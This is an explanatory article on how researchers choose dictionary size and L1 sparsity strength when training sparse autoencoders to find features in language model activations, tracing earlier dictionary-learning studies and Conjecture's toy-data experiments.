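# Choosing Dictionary Size and Sparsity Strength Without Knowing the True Features

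## What are the two settings, and why can the right values not simply be measured?

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, which produce lists of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that researchers often use, the main list at each layer holds 512 numbers for every word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers in the field want to translate these lists into plain properties of the input, such as that the text is in French or that the current word is a surname. Dictionary learning is one way to try this. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, called the dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one property.

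Anyone running the method must first choose two numbers. The dictionary size is the number of directions the dictionary can hold. The sparsity strength sets how heavily training penalises using many directions at once. Different choices produce different dictionaries from the same activations, and there is no way to tell from the activations which choice was right.

### More features than dimensions

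The translation is difficult because many neurons (positions in the list) are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by treating a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

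A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. It can hold far more that are almost at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it.

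Superposition works only when few features are active at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features but at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

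A "true feature" is a direction that generated the data. In artificial data, the experimenter has put the true features there, but in a trained network their existence is only assumed. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define. They settled on a loose definition, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular.

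### The model behind the method

The supposition can be written in one line:

x = Fa

Here x is an activation vector with m entries. F is a table whose n columns are the directions of the true features. The vector a has n entries that give the strength of each feature on this input. Most entries of a are zero, and none is negative.

Even if F were known, x alone would not determine a, because n is larger than m and infinitely many vectors a produce the same x. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that one can often recover a vector from fewer measurements than it has entries if the vector is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. But in a trained network F is also unknown, so the task is to find both F and the many vectors a from a large sample of x alone. This is an old problem called sparse coding, or dictionary learning.

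The number of features, n, is also unknown. When Elhage and colleagues state the task formally, they assume the researcher already has a belief about n. Geometry does little to inform that belief, because a layer with 512 dimensions could hold 300 features, 5,000, or vastly more without violating any theorem about nearly perpendicular directions.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an interim report in which they attacked the problem with about the simplest tool available. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input while keeping few hidden units active. An activation vector x passes through it in two steps:

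c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

The encoder multiplies x by a table of weights W, adds a constant b to each result, and sets negative results to zero. This gives c, a list of non-negative coefficients, one per hidden unit. The decoder multiplies each column of D, called a dictionary element, by its coefficient and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. If training succeeds, D approximates F and c approximates a.

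Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by the L1 coefficient α. K is the dictionary size, and K divided by m is the expansion factor. K and α are the two settings discussed here.

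Each column of D must have length one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty without making the coefficients any sparser. Doubling the length of a column and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty on that coefficient. Repeating this for every column would push the whole penalty toward zero.

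Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, while the Conjecture team trained the two separately. The Conjecture team also divided the penalty by the number of dictionary elements. One team member later called this a mistake because it weakens the pressure towards sparsity as the dictionary grows. An L1 coefficient from the team's interim report therefore cannot be used directly in a study that sums the dictionary coefficients without dividing.

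### What happens when a setting is wrong

If the dictionary is too small, with fewer elements than there are true features, some features will have no element of their own. In its interim report, Conjecture expects such a dictionary to contain either only the most common features or blends of features that tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a network's features would allow claims about what the network does not do, but an incomplete list cannot support such claims.

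If a dictionary is too large, some of its elements may duplicate others, and some may never activate. The extra elements do less obvious damage than a shortage, but they require more computation. A researcher who does not know n also cannot tell whether a dictionary is too large or still too small.

In the simplest case, one feature is active with strength s and one dictionary element points in exactly the right direction. The loss is then (s − c)² + αc, where α is the L1 coefficient and c is the element's activation, and it is smallest at c = s − α/2. With s = 2 and α = 1, the best activation is 1.5, so the penalty pulls the activation below the correct value even when the direction is perfect. A commenter on the interim report pointed out this defect using the same numbers. With the same s, the best activation reaches zero at α = 4. As α rises, weak features disappear first, and eventually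 nothing activates.

When α is too low, too many elements activate. The copy of the input may be excellent, but several elements together represent a single feature, and little constrains any of them to point in the right direction.

The two settings also interact. The Conjecture team found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients in their artificial data, so searching over one setting while holding the other fixed can lead to the wrong value.

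### How to score a dictionary when the answer is known

With artificial data one can compare the dictionary directly with the features that generated it. The comparison has to ignore order, since nothing obliges the first dictionary element to match the first true feature. The interim report uses the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS(F, D) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each true feature fᵢ, the formula takes its highest cosine similarity with any dictionary element dⱼ, then averages these values over all n features.

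Suppose there are two true features in a plane, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and a dictionary of three elements, (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines of f₁ with the three elements are 0.8, 0 and −1, so its best match scores 0.8. The cosines of f₂ are 0.6, 1 and 0, so its best match scores 1. The MMCS is the average of these two scores, 0.9. The third element does not affect the result. This is convenient when the two sets differ in size, but it also means the score does not penalize useless or duplicate elements. The score is also not symmetric. Matching each dictionary element to its closest true feature instead gives best scores of 0.8, 1 and 0, which average 0.6.

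MMCS can also count a blended direction twice, once for each feature it mixes. A dictionary whose only element is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features, has an MMCS of 0.71 although it isolates neither. Such scores are easy to reach by accident in two dimensions, but a high MMCS is much harder to reach that way in several hundred, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

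MMCS requires the true features F, which are unknown in a real network. The natural substitute is reconstruction error, which can be measured without F. One could then train many autoencoders and keep the one with the lowest error.

The same two features show the difficulty. In the dictionary (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), every element is 45 degrees from the nearest true feature. An input that contains only f₁ equals 0.71 times the first element plus 0.71 times the second, and an input that contains only f₂ equals 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the third. An encoder that takes the inner product of the input with each element and applies a ReLU computes these coefficients. It also reconstructs every non-negative mixture of the two features with zero error, even though the dictionary contains neither true feature and its MMCS is 0.71.

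Testing on fresh data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, changes nothing here, because the wrong dictionary reproduces fresh data just as well.

The two dictionaries differ in loss only through the penalty. For an input with a single feature at strength 1, the coefficients sum to 1 if the dictionary holds the true features and to about 1.41 if it holds the tilted ones, so the difference in loss is about 0.41α. At α = 0 the losses are equal, and at a very small α the correct dictionary's advantage is so small that imperfect training can outweigh it. The Conjecture team saw a corresponding pattern on their artificial data, where autoencoders with too low an L1 coefficient reached a low reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly.

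The true dictionary's advantage also depends on the data. If both features are active at strength 1, the true dictionary needs coefficients that sum to 2, while the tilted one needs only its first element, with a coefficient of 1.41. The penalty favours the true dictionary over the tilted one only if fewer than about four in ten inputs contain both features. The method therefore has to assume that features are sparse, and α has to be chosen without having observed how sparse they are.

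The total loss is no better as a guide. Lowering α can only lower the minimum achievable loss, so a researcher who picks the run with the lowest total will always end up at α = 0. Enlarging the dictionary at α = 0 cannot worsen the best possible reconstruction, since the extra elements can go unused. Choosing by either total loss or reconstruction error therefore favours no penalty and the largest dictionary one can train, whatever the true features are.

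A dictionary of the correct size can reconstruct the data respectably and still miss almost all of the true features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly 3,200 elements, trained at matched sparsity. Two modern variants of the sparse autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a dictionary element with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The result needs some care because these variants left a third of the variance unexplained and enforce sparsity by means other than an L1 penalty. A different variant also recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in the same setting.

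Theoretical guarantees of recovering the true features are conditional. Cunningham and colleagues cite a textbook proof by Wright and Ma that minimising an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. Shi and colleagues cite a later analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025), in which the best possible sparse autoencoder finds the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. It is unknown whether a language model's activations meet the conditions of either result, and checking would require knowing the features.

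The score that would identify the right dictionary size and L1 coefficient requires the true features, which the dictionary was supposed to supply. The Conjecture team therefore looked for signs that a researcher can check without knowing the true features. They proposed counting dictionary elements that never activate, looking for flat stretches in the loss, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

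## How did earlier studies of language representations set these values?

Researchers had applied dictionary learning to language for several years before the Conjecture team wrote its report. They mostly chose the dictionary size and sparsity strength by trying a few values and looking at the results. The first studies worked on word vectors, which are lists of numbers (often 300) that represent each word by the words that tend to occur near it. A word has the same vector wherever it appears, so the clothing and sporting senses of "tie" share one vector.

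### Five atoms out of about 2,000

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one made-up word, and trained a vector for it. They then compared this vector with the one they predicted from the vectors of the two original words. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.90 for one kind of word vector and 0.91 for another. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that word vectors are sums of simpler parts, but it doesn't show how many parts there are in total.

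Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They called the dictionary elements "atoms of discourse" because each one seemed to correspond to a topic. They set a hard limit, k, on the number of atoms per word, instead of using an L1 penalty, and minimised the reconstruction error within that limit. They settled on k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms, an expansion factor of nearly 7.

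Arora and colleagues report that a limit of k = 5 atoms per word worked best in their experiments, and that raising k often brought in atoms unrelated to any sense of the word. They explain that the atoms that make up a word tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of their coefficients add up to at most about the squared length of the word vector. For a vector of length 1, five equal coefficients can each be about 0.45, while 25 can each be only 0.2. In 300 dimensions, the best match among 2,000 random directions would also have an inner product of about 0.2 with the vector by chance, so a coefficient that small does not distinguish a real sense from noise.

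Even five atoms were too many for some words. The five for "tie" relate to clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The authors note that the last atom or two are often mistakes, as happened here. They also tried letting the limit, k, vary from word to word, for example with the word's frequency, but a fixed limit of five seemed to do just as well. They give no scores for other values, so a reader cannot tell how much worse three or ten would have been.

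To set the number of atoms, the researchers ran the algorithm several times from different random starting points and compared the dictionaries. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another, and merging the runs and removing duplicates gave a dictionary about the same size as each original. Suppose two runs produce 2,000 atoms each. The merged dictionary has 2,200 atoms if 90 per cent of them match, and 3,000 if only half do. The larger size would suggest that each run had found only part of a larger set.

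This comparison between runs requires no knowledge of the true features, and it is the closest these early studies come to a principled way of choosing dictionary size. But Arora and colleagues report the overlap only for dictionaries of about 2,000 atoms, so dictionaries of 1,000 or 4,000 might also be reproducible. Runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. For example, if the dictionary has only one atom, every successful run finds the same direction, which is a blend of everything in the data.

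The degree of agreement also depends on the measure. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results for several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each trained repeatedly on the small language model Pythia-160M from different random starts. With about 32 elements active per input, one kind, called MP-SAE, scored 0.84 on one measure of agreement and 0.51 on another. These dictionaries contained on average 874 duplicated elements. At that sparsity, the standard ReLU autoencoder had the highest agreement of the five kinds on both measures but the worst reconstruction.

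Arora and colleagues could make no sense of about 100 of their 2,000 atoms. They removed these by checking for atoms that a large number of words used or that had no word close to them. They explained that a simple model of language cannot account for every pattern of co-occurrence, such as those due to grammar and very common words, and so needs some atoms to absorb what is left over. They did not conclude that the dictionary was too large. They even considered it too coarse for one of their tests, in which the algorithm had to pick out a word's true senses from a list. WordNet, a dictionary database, distinguishes far more than 2,000 senses, so they used the word vectors alongside the atoms. Their repeated runs had therefore found a stable number of topics, and a researcher who wanted word senses would have needed a finer dictionary.

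### A penalty in place of a fixed limit

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, objected to fixing the number of elements per word because some words combine more meanings than others. They instead used an L1 penalty, which lets the number vary. Arora and colleagues had found no benefit from varying the limit, but neither group compared the two approaches on the same vectors.

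Zhang and colleagues chose a dictionary of 1,000 elements for 300-dimensional vectors. They tried sparsity penalties from 0.3 to 1 and used 0.5. They comment on the choice of dictionary size only in a footnote, where they write that other settings gave "qualitatively similar" results and that the differences were beyond the scope of the work.

The effect of their penalty of 0.5 depends on the length of the vectors. They minimised half the squared error plus the penalty, so 0.5 corresponds to an L1 coefficient of 1 in the loss given earlier, and the penalty sets a lone component weaker than 0.5 to zero. The word vectors had an average length of about 7.2, so the cutoff was around 7 per cent of a typical vector's length. The same penalty on vectors one-tenth as long would have removed most of their content.

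Zhang and colleagues could name more than 90 per cent of the elements from the words that activated them most, with labels such as "medical", "fruit" and "superlative". Some of the remaining elements were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary. Others were active on words that were all rare or all common, whatever their meaning. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this grouping by frequency came partly from their training procedure, which sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Odd elements can therefore result from choices unrelated to dictionary size or sparsity.

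Zhang and colleagues also found several elements with nearly the same meaning, including a whole group for the past tense. These duplicates could mean that the dictionary was too large, but they kept all the elements and grouped those that tended to be active together. Using the groups to solve analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman" raised accuracy from 72.7 to 78.0 per cent for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The dictionary was useful despite the duplicates, but this result is not a reason to prefer 1,000 elements to 500.

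### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Word vectors ignore context, whereas a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes a new vector for each word in each sentence. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per word at each layer. They trained one dictionary on the vectors from all the layers, reasoning that each layer adds its output to its input, so information from early layers should still be present in later ones.

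Neither their method description nor their appendix on the optimisation gives the number of elements. They write only that the dictionary typically has more elements than the vectors have dimensions. A later study of a much larger language model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes their work as "non-overcomplete" dictionary learning, meaning that the elements did not outnumber the dimensions. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a dictionary with no more than 768 elements would be too small if BERT uses superposition.

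The sparsity penalty is better documented. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) reports in its preprint's appendix that values from 0.03 to 3 were tried and 0.27 was chosen. It gives no reason for the choice. The highest value is a hundred times the lowest, so the results at the two ends must have looked very different, but the appendix does not compare them.

One training run took about two days on a single graphics card, so a thorough search of ten dictionary sizes with ten penalties each would have taken more than half a year on that card. The equivalent run for Zhang and colleagues took two to three hours.

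### What readable examples can establish

Yun and colleagues judged their dictionary mainly by reading the words and contexts that activated each element most strongly, but they also ran some stricter tests. One element seemed to respond to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the room". To check this, they took sentences containing "left" from a corpus that people had labelled by part of speech, and tried to identify the verbs using only that element's activation at layer 4. They found 95.8 per cent of the verbs, and 97.2 per cent of the words they marked as verbs were verbs. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech did about equally well.

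For another element, which seemed to detect a run of adjectives, they edited the text and measured how the activation changed. It was 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with different adjectives, 7.8 with three of the adjectives removed, and zero on an unrelated sentence.

These are good tests of individual elements. They show that an element responds to a particular pattern, including in sentences the authors wrote themselves. They can also reveal when the penalty is far too high or low.

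Readability checks are much less useful for choosing between reasonable settings. The element for "left" might appear in a dictionary of 500 elements and again in one of 5,000, and it would pass the same test in both. In the word-vector studies, Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 elements and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000, both for 300-dimensional vectors, and both groups found most of their elements easy to interpret. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors came from different training methods and text, but readability would not have given either group a reason to adopt the other's number.

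Reading examples also cannot reveal which features are missing. If a dictionary has no element for a feature, there are no examples to read, so every element could be clear even if half the features were absent. The strongest examples can also hide an element's mixed meaning. If an element responds strongly to adjectives and weakly to something unrelated, the weak responses will not reach the top of the list. The result also depends on the reader's effort. Zhang and colleagues thought that some of the elements they could not name might have a meaning that someone could find by working harder to summarise them.

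### The size of the dictionary as an open question

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues described several ways of dealing with superposition. One was to train networks without it. Another was to look for an overcomplete basis, meaning a dictionary with more elements than dimensions, in a network that had already been trained, as Arora and colleagues had done with word vectors. But the formal version of this task starts from an assumption about the number of features, a number that Arora and colleagues had tried to estimate from repeated runs.

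Statistics and signal processing already had methods for estimating such a number, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues cite the four works below.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2012), in *An MDL Framework for Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning*, treat the choice as a compression problem. They choose the dictionary that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the dictionary itself, the coefficients for each input, and the remaining error. A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more bits to describe. Each coefficient also takes more bits, because the description must specify which element it belongs to. Doubling the number of elements adds one bit to each of these labels if all the elements are equally common. With 20 active elements per input and a million inputs, that adds 20 million bits, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it saves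 more than that elsewhere.

Description length measures the effects of dictionary size and sparsity strength in the same unit, and researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. The values it selects depend on the assumed distributions of the errors and coefficients, and on how precisely they are recorded. The shortest description also may not use the true features.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, infer the number of dictionary elements along with the elements themselves. They start with a generous upper limit and give each element its own probability of being active, with a prior that most of these probabilities are close to zero. Elements that do not help explain the data go unused, and the number still in use is the estimate. The model assumes that elements activate independently and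 that the noise is Gaussian. Independence is doubtful for language, where a text about hospitals is also likely to mention doctors.

Two studies in biology relied on stability across repeated runs, as Arora and colleagues did. Both used non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes data as sums of patterns with no negative numbers. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and Molecular Pattern Discovery Using Matrix Factorization*, used it to sort tissue samples by gene activity. For each number of patterns, they ran the algorithm many times and recorded how often each pair of samples fell in the same group. They looked for the number at which this consistency began to fall. The procedure assigns each sample to a single group, which suits types of leukaemia better than activations that contain many features at once.

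In *Stability-Driven Nonnegative Matrix Factorization to Interpret Spatial Gene Expression and Build Local Gene Networks*, Wu, Joseph and colleagues (2016) compared the patterns directly. They matched each pattern from one run with its closest counterpart in another, did the same in the opposite direction, and averaged the results, which is close to computing the MMCS in both directions. They applied this method to images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos and settled on 21 patterns. Their approach assumes that the right number of patterns is the one at which independent runs agree best. This assumption is easier to defend for 21 patterns, which a biologist can compare with the known anatomy of an embryo, than for thousands of directions in a language model.

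## What did data with known features show about the two settings?

Before trying its methods on a language model, the Conjecture team trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. It tried many combinations of dictionary size and L1 coefficient and checked which ones recovered those features. A roughly tenfold range of L1 coefficients did, and a dictionary could be several times too large without much harm. The way the team had written its loss made larger dictionaries appear to need larger L1 coefficients.

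### How the team built the data

The team chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. A typical pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.06, positive or negative.

Each artificial activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of these directions. On average, 5 of the 512 features are active at once, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. A vector might be 0.9 times one direction plus 0.4 times another, plus three more such terms. Interference is mild, since a readout along an inactive feature's direction typically picks up about 0.08 from the active features, whose average strength is 0.5.

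In a language model, some features are presumably much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. To imitate this, the team gave its features unequal and correlated probabilities of being active. It first drew 512 random numbers, one per feature, from a normal distribution in which some entries tend to be high or low together. It turned each number into a provisional probability by taking the share of a standard normal distribution below it, so 0 became 0.5 and 1 became 0.84. It then multiplied these probabilities by a factor that shrank exponentially from the first feature to the last, and rescaled them to add up to 5, the intended average number of active features.

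The exponential factor can make some features much rarer than others. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), a later project with the same numbers of dimensions, features and active features, set the decay at 0.99, so each feature was 1 per cent less likely to be active than the one before. Without the random part of the probabilities, the first feature would be active in about 5 per cent of the vectors and the last in about 0.03 per cent. MMCS gives every feature equal weight, so a dictionary that learned only the common features would score badly on such data.

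The features were only weakly correlated. A commenter on the interim report pointed out, and the team agreed, that the procedure correlates only the features' probabilities. Once those are known, seeing one feature active gives no further information about another. If two features each have a fixed probability of 4 per cent, they appear together in 0.16 per cent of the vectors, as two unrelated features would. In real text, features for hospitals and doctors would occur together far more often. An autoencoder is most likely to blend features that occur together, so blending was less likely with these data than with real text.

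### Which settings recovered the true features

The team first fixed the dictionary at the correct size, 512 elements, and varied the L1 coefficient. The dictionary's MMCS with the true features was high for coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 and lower on either side. In 256 dimensions, a dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19, so chance cannot explain the high values.

The team and a couple of other researchers it consulted had not been sure that this would work. An autoencoder might have learned a dictionary that reconstructed the data well without containing the true features, like the tilted dictionary in the earlier example. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* also tried principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older standard methods for finding directions in data. Both failed, returning only blends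 of the most frequent features.

Next, the team fixed the L1 coefficient at 0.1 and varied the dictionary size. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, or 512 to 4,096 elements, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. Dictionaries with fewer than 512 elements did worse, as expected with more features than elements.

However, MMCS is a poor guide to how a small dictionary fails. A dictionary with 256 elements, each exactly matching a true feature, would score about 0.59, because each of the 256 missing features would still have a chance match of about 0.18. If every element were instead an even blend of two features, the score would rise to about 0.71.

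One group of readers asked the team to show the best match for each feature separately, partly because an average can hide differences between features. An average of 0.6 could mean that the dictionary represents every feature moderately well, or that it represents half of them exactly and the rest hardly at all. The team agreed that the separate matches would be worth seeing. This ambiguity does not threaten the main result, because an MMCS close to 1 leaves little room for it.

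The team also tried adding random noise to the autoencoder's inputs, hoping to widen the range of workable L1 coefficients. They tested this on an easier version of the data, with uncorrelated and equally common features. The autoencoders again recovered the features, but the noise had little effect on the range. The noise level also had a narrower workable range than the L1 coefficient, so the team dropped the idea rather than tune a third, more sensitive setting.

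### Why larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties

When the team varied dictionary size and sparsity strength together, the region of good recovery formed a diagonal band. A researcher would therefore have to search over both at once. With ten candidate values for each, that takes 100 training runs instead of about 20.

Charlie Steiner, who commented on the report, could not see why a larger dictionary should need a larger L1 coefficient. Adding 3,584 elements that never activate to an autoencoder with 512 elements would change neither the reconstruction nor the sum of the activations, so the penalty should start to ruin the reconstruction at the same coefficient as before. Steiner considered whether extra elements might help training escape from bad solutions, but he thought this argument was weak and asked whether the team was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere.

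It was dividing the penalty by the number of dictionary elements. The formula in the report had left this out, and the team corrected it after Steiner's question:

loss = (1/m)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/K)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)

Each unit of activation adds α/K to the loss, where α is the L1 coefficient and K is the dictionary size. With α = 0.1, this is about 0.000195 for 512 elements and about 0.000024 for 4,096 elements, an eighth as much. Raising α to 0.8 gives the larger dictionary the same penalty as the smaller one. In general, α has to grow in proportion to K to keep the penalty constant. This relationship is a straight diagonal line when both axes are logarithmic, as they were in the team's plot.

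The team at first defended the averaging, replying to Steiner that without it the size of the penalty would change wildly with the size of the dictionary, and that averaging made the two settings more independent. This would be right if the number of active elements grew in proportion to the size of the dictionary, as it roughly does at the start of training, when a random encoder activates about half of its elements. But after successful training, the number of active elements depends mainly on the data. If five features are present, a good dictionary needs about five active elements, whether it has 512 elements or 4,096. The sum of the activations therefore stays about the same as the dictionary grows, while the average falls.

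In June 2023, researchers repeating the experiments found that the diagonals followed a nearly constant ratio of dictionary size to L1 coefficient. They removed the division by dictionary size, and the same coefficient then worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes. They were using a small transformer by then, so the artefact was not limited to the toy data.

Sharkey was the team member who later regretted the division. As he remembered it, Logan Smith had identified the problem while working on the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

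### Which results survive the correction

The working range of 0.03 to 0.3 survives, because the team kept the dictionary at 512 elements throughout that experiment. To convert it for a summed penalty, one can multiply the whole loss by m, which does not change which dictionary is best:

m × loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (αm/K)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)

The equivalent coefficient for a summed penalty is therefore αm/K, or α divided by the expansion factor. The expansion factor here was 2, so the working range becomes 0.015 to 0.15.

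These penalties are weak: they lower the activation of a lone feature by half the coefficient, or 0.0075 to 0.075. Feature strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the penalty reduces to zero less than 1 per cent of a feature's activations at the lower end of the working range and 7 to 8 per cent at the upper end.

The experiment on dictionary size is harder to interpret because the team meant to change only the size, but the penalty on each unit of activation also fell as the dictionary grew. The table shows how much the penalty fell.

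| Dictionary size | Multiple of the true number of features | What α = 0.1 amounts to at 512 elements | α needed to keep the penalty constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 0.0125 | 0.8 |

At 512 elements, the lower end of the working range was about 0.03. With α fixed at 0.1, the effective penalty falls below that level once the dictionary has more than about 1,700 elements, 3.3 times the true number. The slow fall in MMCS could therefore come from the surplus elements, the weakening penalty, or both. The team had suspected that the L1 coefficient was involved, but interpreted this as a real interaction between the two settings.

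The claim that an oversized dictionary can still recover the features is better supported. At eight times the true size, recovery was almost complete even though the penalty was only an eighth of its original strength. This is a little surprising, because that penalty would have been too weak for a dictionary of 512 elements. One possible reason is that more elements give each true feature more chances of a good match, while elements that match nothing don't affect MMCS.

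The correction shortens the search, since a researcher can find a good L1 coefficient at one dictionary size and keep it while trying others. It does not prove that the two settings are independent. When two features are often active together, a single element for the combination can incur a smaller L1 penalty than two separate ones, as in the earlier two-feature example. A larger dictionary has more room for such elements, so the best coefficient might still depend on dictionary size. The toy data were unlikely to show this because their features had little tendency to occur together.

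The team used the averaged penalty in all its experiments, including the tests of its three methods for choosing the settings. In each experiment, enlarging the dictionary at a fixed L1 coefficient also weakened the penalty.

### How closely the toy data resembled a language model

The toy data is still unrealistic even with the corrected loss. Readers of the interim report raised several objections, and the team accepted most of them.

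Steiner thought that two features per dimension was too few and asked the team to vary the ratio. Another group of readers expected 512 features in 256 dimensions to form mostly antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. A space of 256 dimensions has room for exactly 256 such pairs at right angles to each other, so the features would hardly interfere. The readers became less sure of this argument when they noticed that the team had chosen its directions at random, which does not produce such pairs. The team still agreed that real networks have much stronger interference and that this probably explained a lot of the difference between its toy and language model results. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge moved to toy data with eight features per dimension in *Minor sparse coding update* (2023).

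Another reader, Ryan Greenblatt, asked why all the features had the same range of strengths, since nothing guarantees this in a real network. The team replied that there was no principled reason and that it should probably try features of different sizes.

This objection matters for the choice of L1 coefficient because the penalty lowers every activation by the same amount, however strong the feature usually is. At the upper end of the working range, the reduction of 0.075 sets 7.5 per cent of activations to zero for a feature whose strength ranges up to 1, and 75 per cent for a feature that only reaches 0.1. For one that only reaches 0.01, even the lower end of the range sets 75 per cent to zero. The tenfold range of good coefficients may therefore depend heavily on the features having equal strengths, and a network with very unequal features might have no single coefficient that suits all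 of them.

Greenblatt also asked why the team had placed the features by hand instead of training a small network to compress many features into fewer dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and then trying to recover them from its activations. The team answered that such networks spread their features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart without the need to train another large table of weights. It was more receptive to a further suggestion to train a network to compute with features in superposition. The experimenter would still know the true features, but training would have arranged them to suit the network's task. The team called this a possible middle ground between toy data and language models, and later admitted that the readers' comments had made it less confident in its way of generating data.

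The team listed possible shortcomings of its data with known features. A real feature's direction might vary slightly from one input to the next, and real activations might contain background noise that no dictionary can explain. The language model activations it studied were usually positive, whereas its random directions had as many negative entries as positive ones. The team had not tried different degrees of correlation, and it wondered whether its common and rare features differed enough in frequency.

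Even so, the data were more elaborate than some others were using. An Anthropic researcher commented that his group had worked only with synthetic features that were uncorrelated and equally common. Artificial datasets have since become much larger. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has tools that generate data with more than 10,000 features on a single graphics card. The features can be correlated and can form hierarchies, in which a specific feature is active only when a more general one is. According to *SynthSAEBench*, earlier studies of these effects were small and each used its own data, so nobody could compare their autoencoders directly.

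Most of these objections call for more realistic data that still contain many sparse features. One commenter instead suggested testing the methods on data that clearly do not have many features, such as points from a dozen clusters or random points in a square. If the methods still favored a large dictionary, a similar result on a language model would be weak evidence that the model has many features. The team replied that it would also be curious to see the results.

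## Do elements that never activate show that a dictionary is too large?

Conjecture's first method is to count dead elements, which are dictionary elements that don't activate on any input over a long stretch of data. If a dictionary has no more elements than there are true features, every element has something useful to represent, so none should be dead. If it has more, the L1 penalty should keep the extra elements from activating, because their activation would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction. A researcher could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead elements first appear and take that size as the number of true features.

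In the team's autoencoder, a dead element normally stays dead. It outputs zero on every input, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and training gets no signal for adjusting them. The count of dead elements at the end of a run therefore includes those that died early, before the dictionary had learned much.

### The test on toy data

The team called an element dead if it had not activated in a set number of the most recent minibatches, the small groups of inputs used in each training step. On the toy data, which had 512 true features, dead elements almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 elements or fewer. They began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the L1 coefficient too high. The largest dictionary and coefficient without dead elements fell inside the range where the dictionary best matched the true features.

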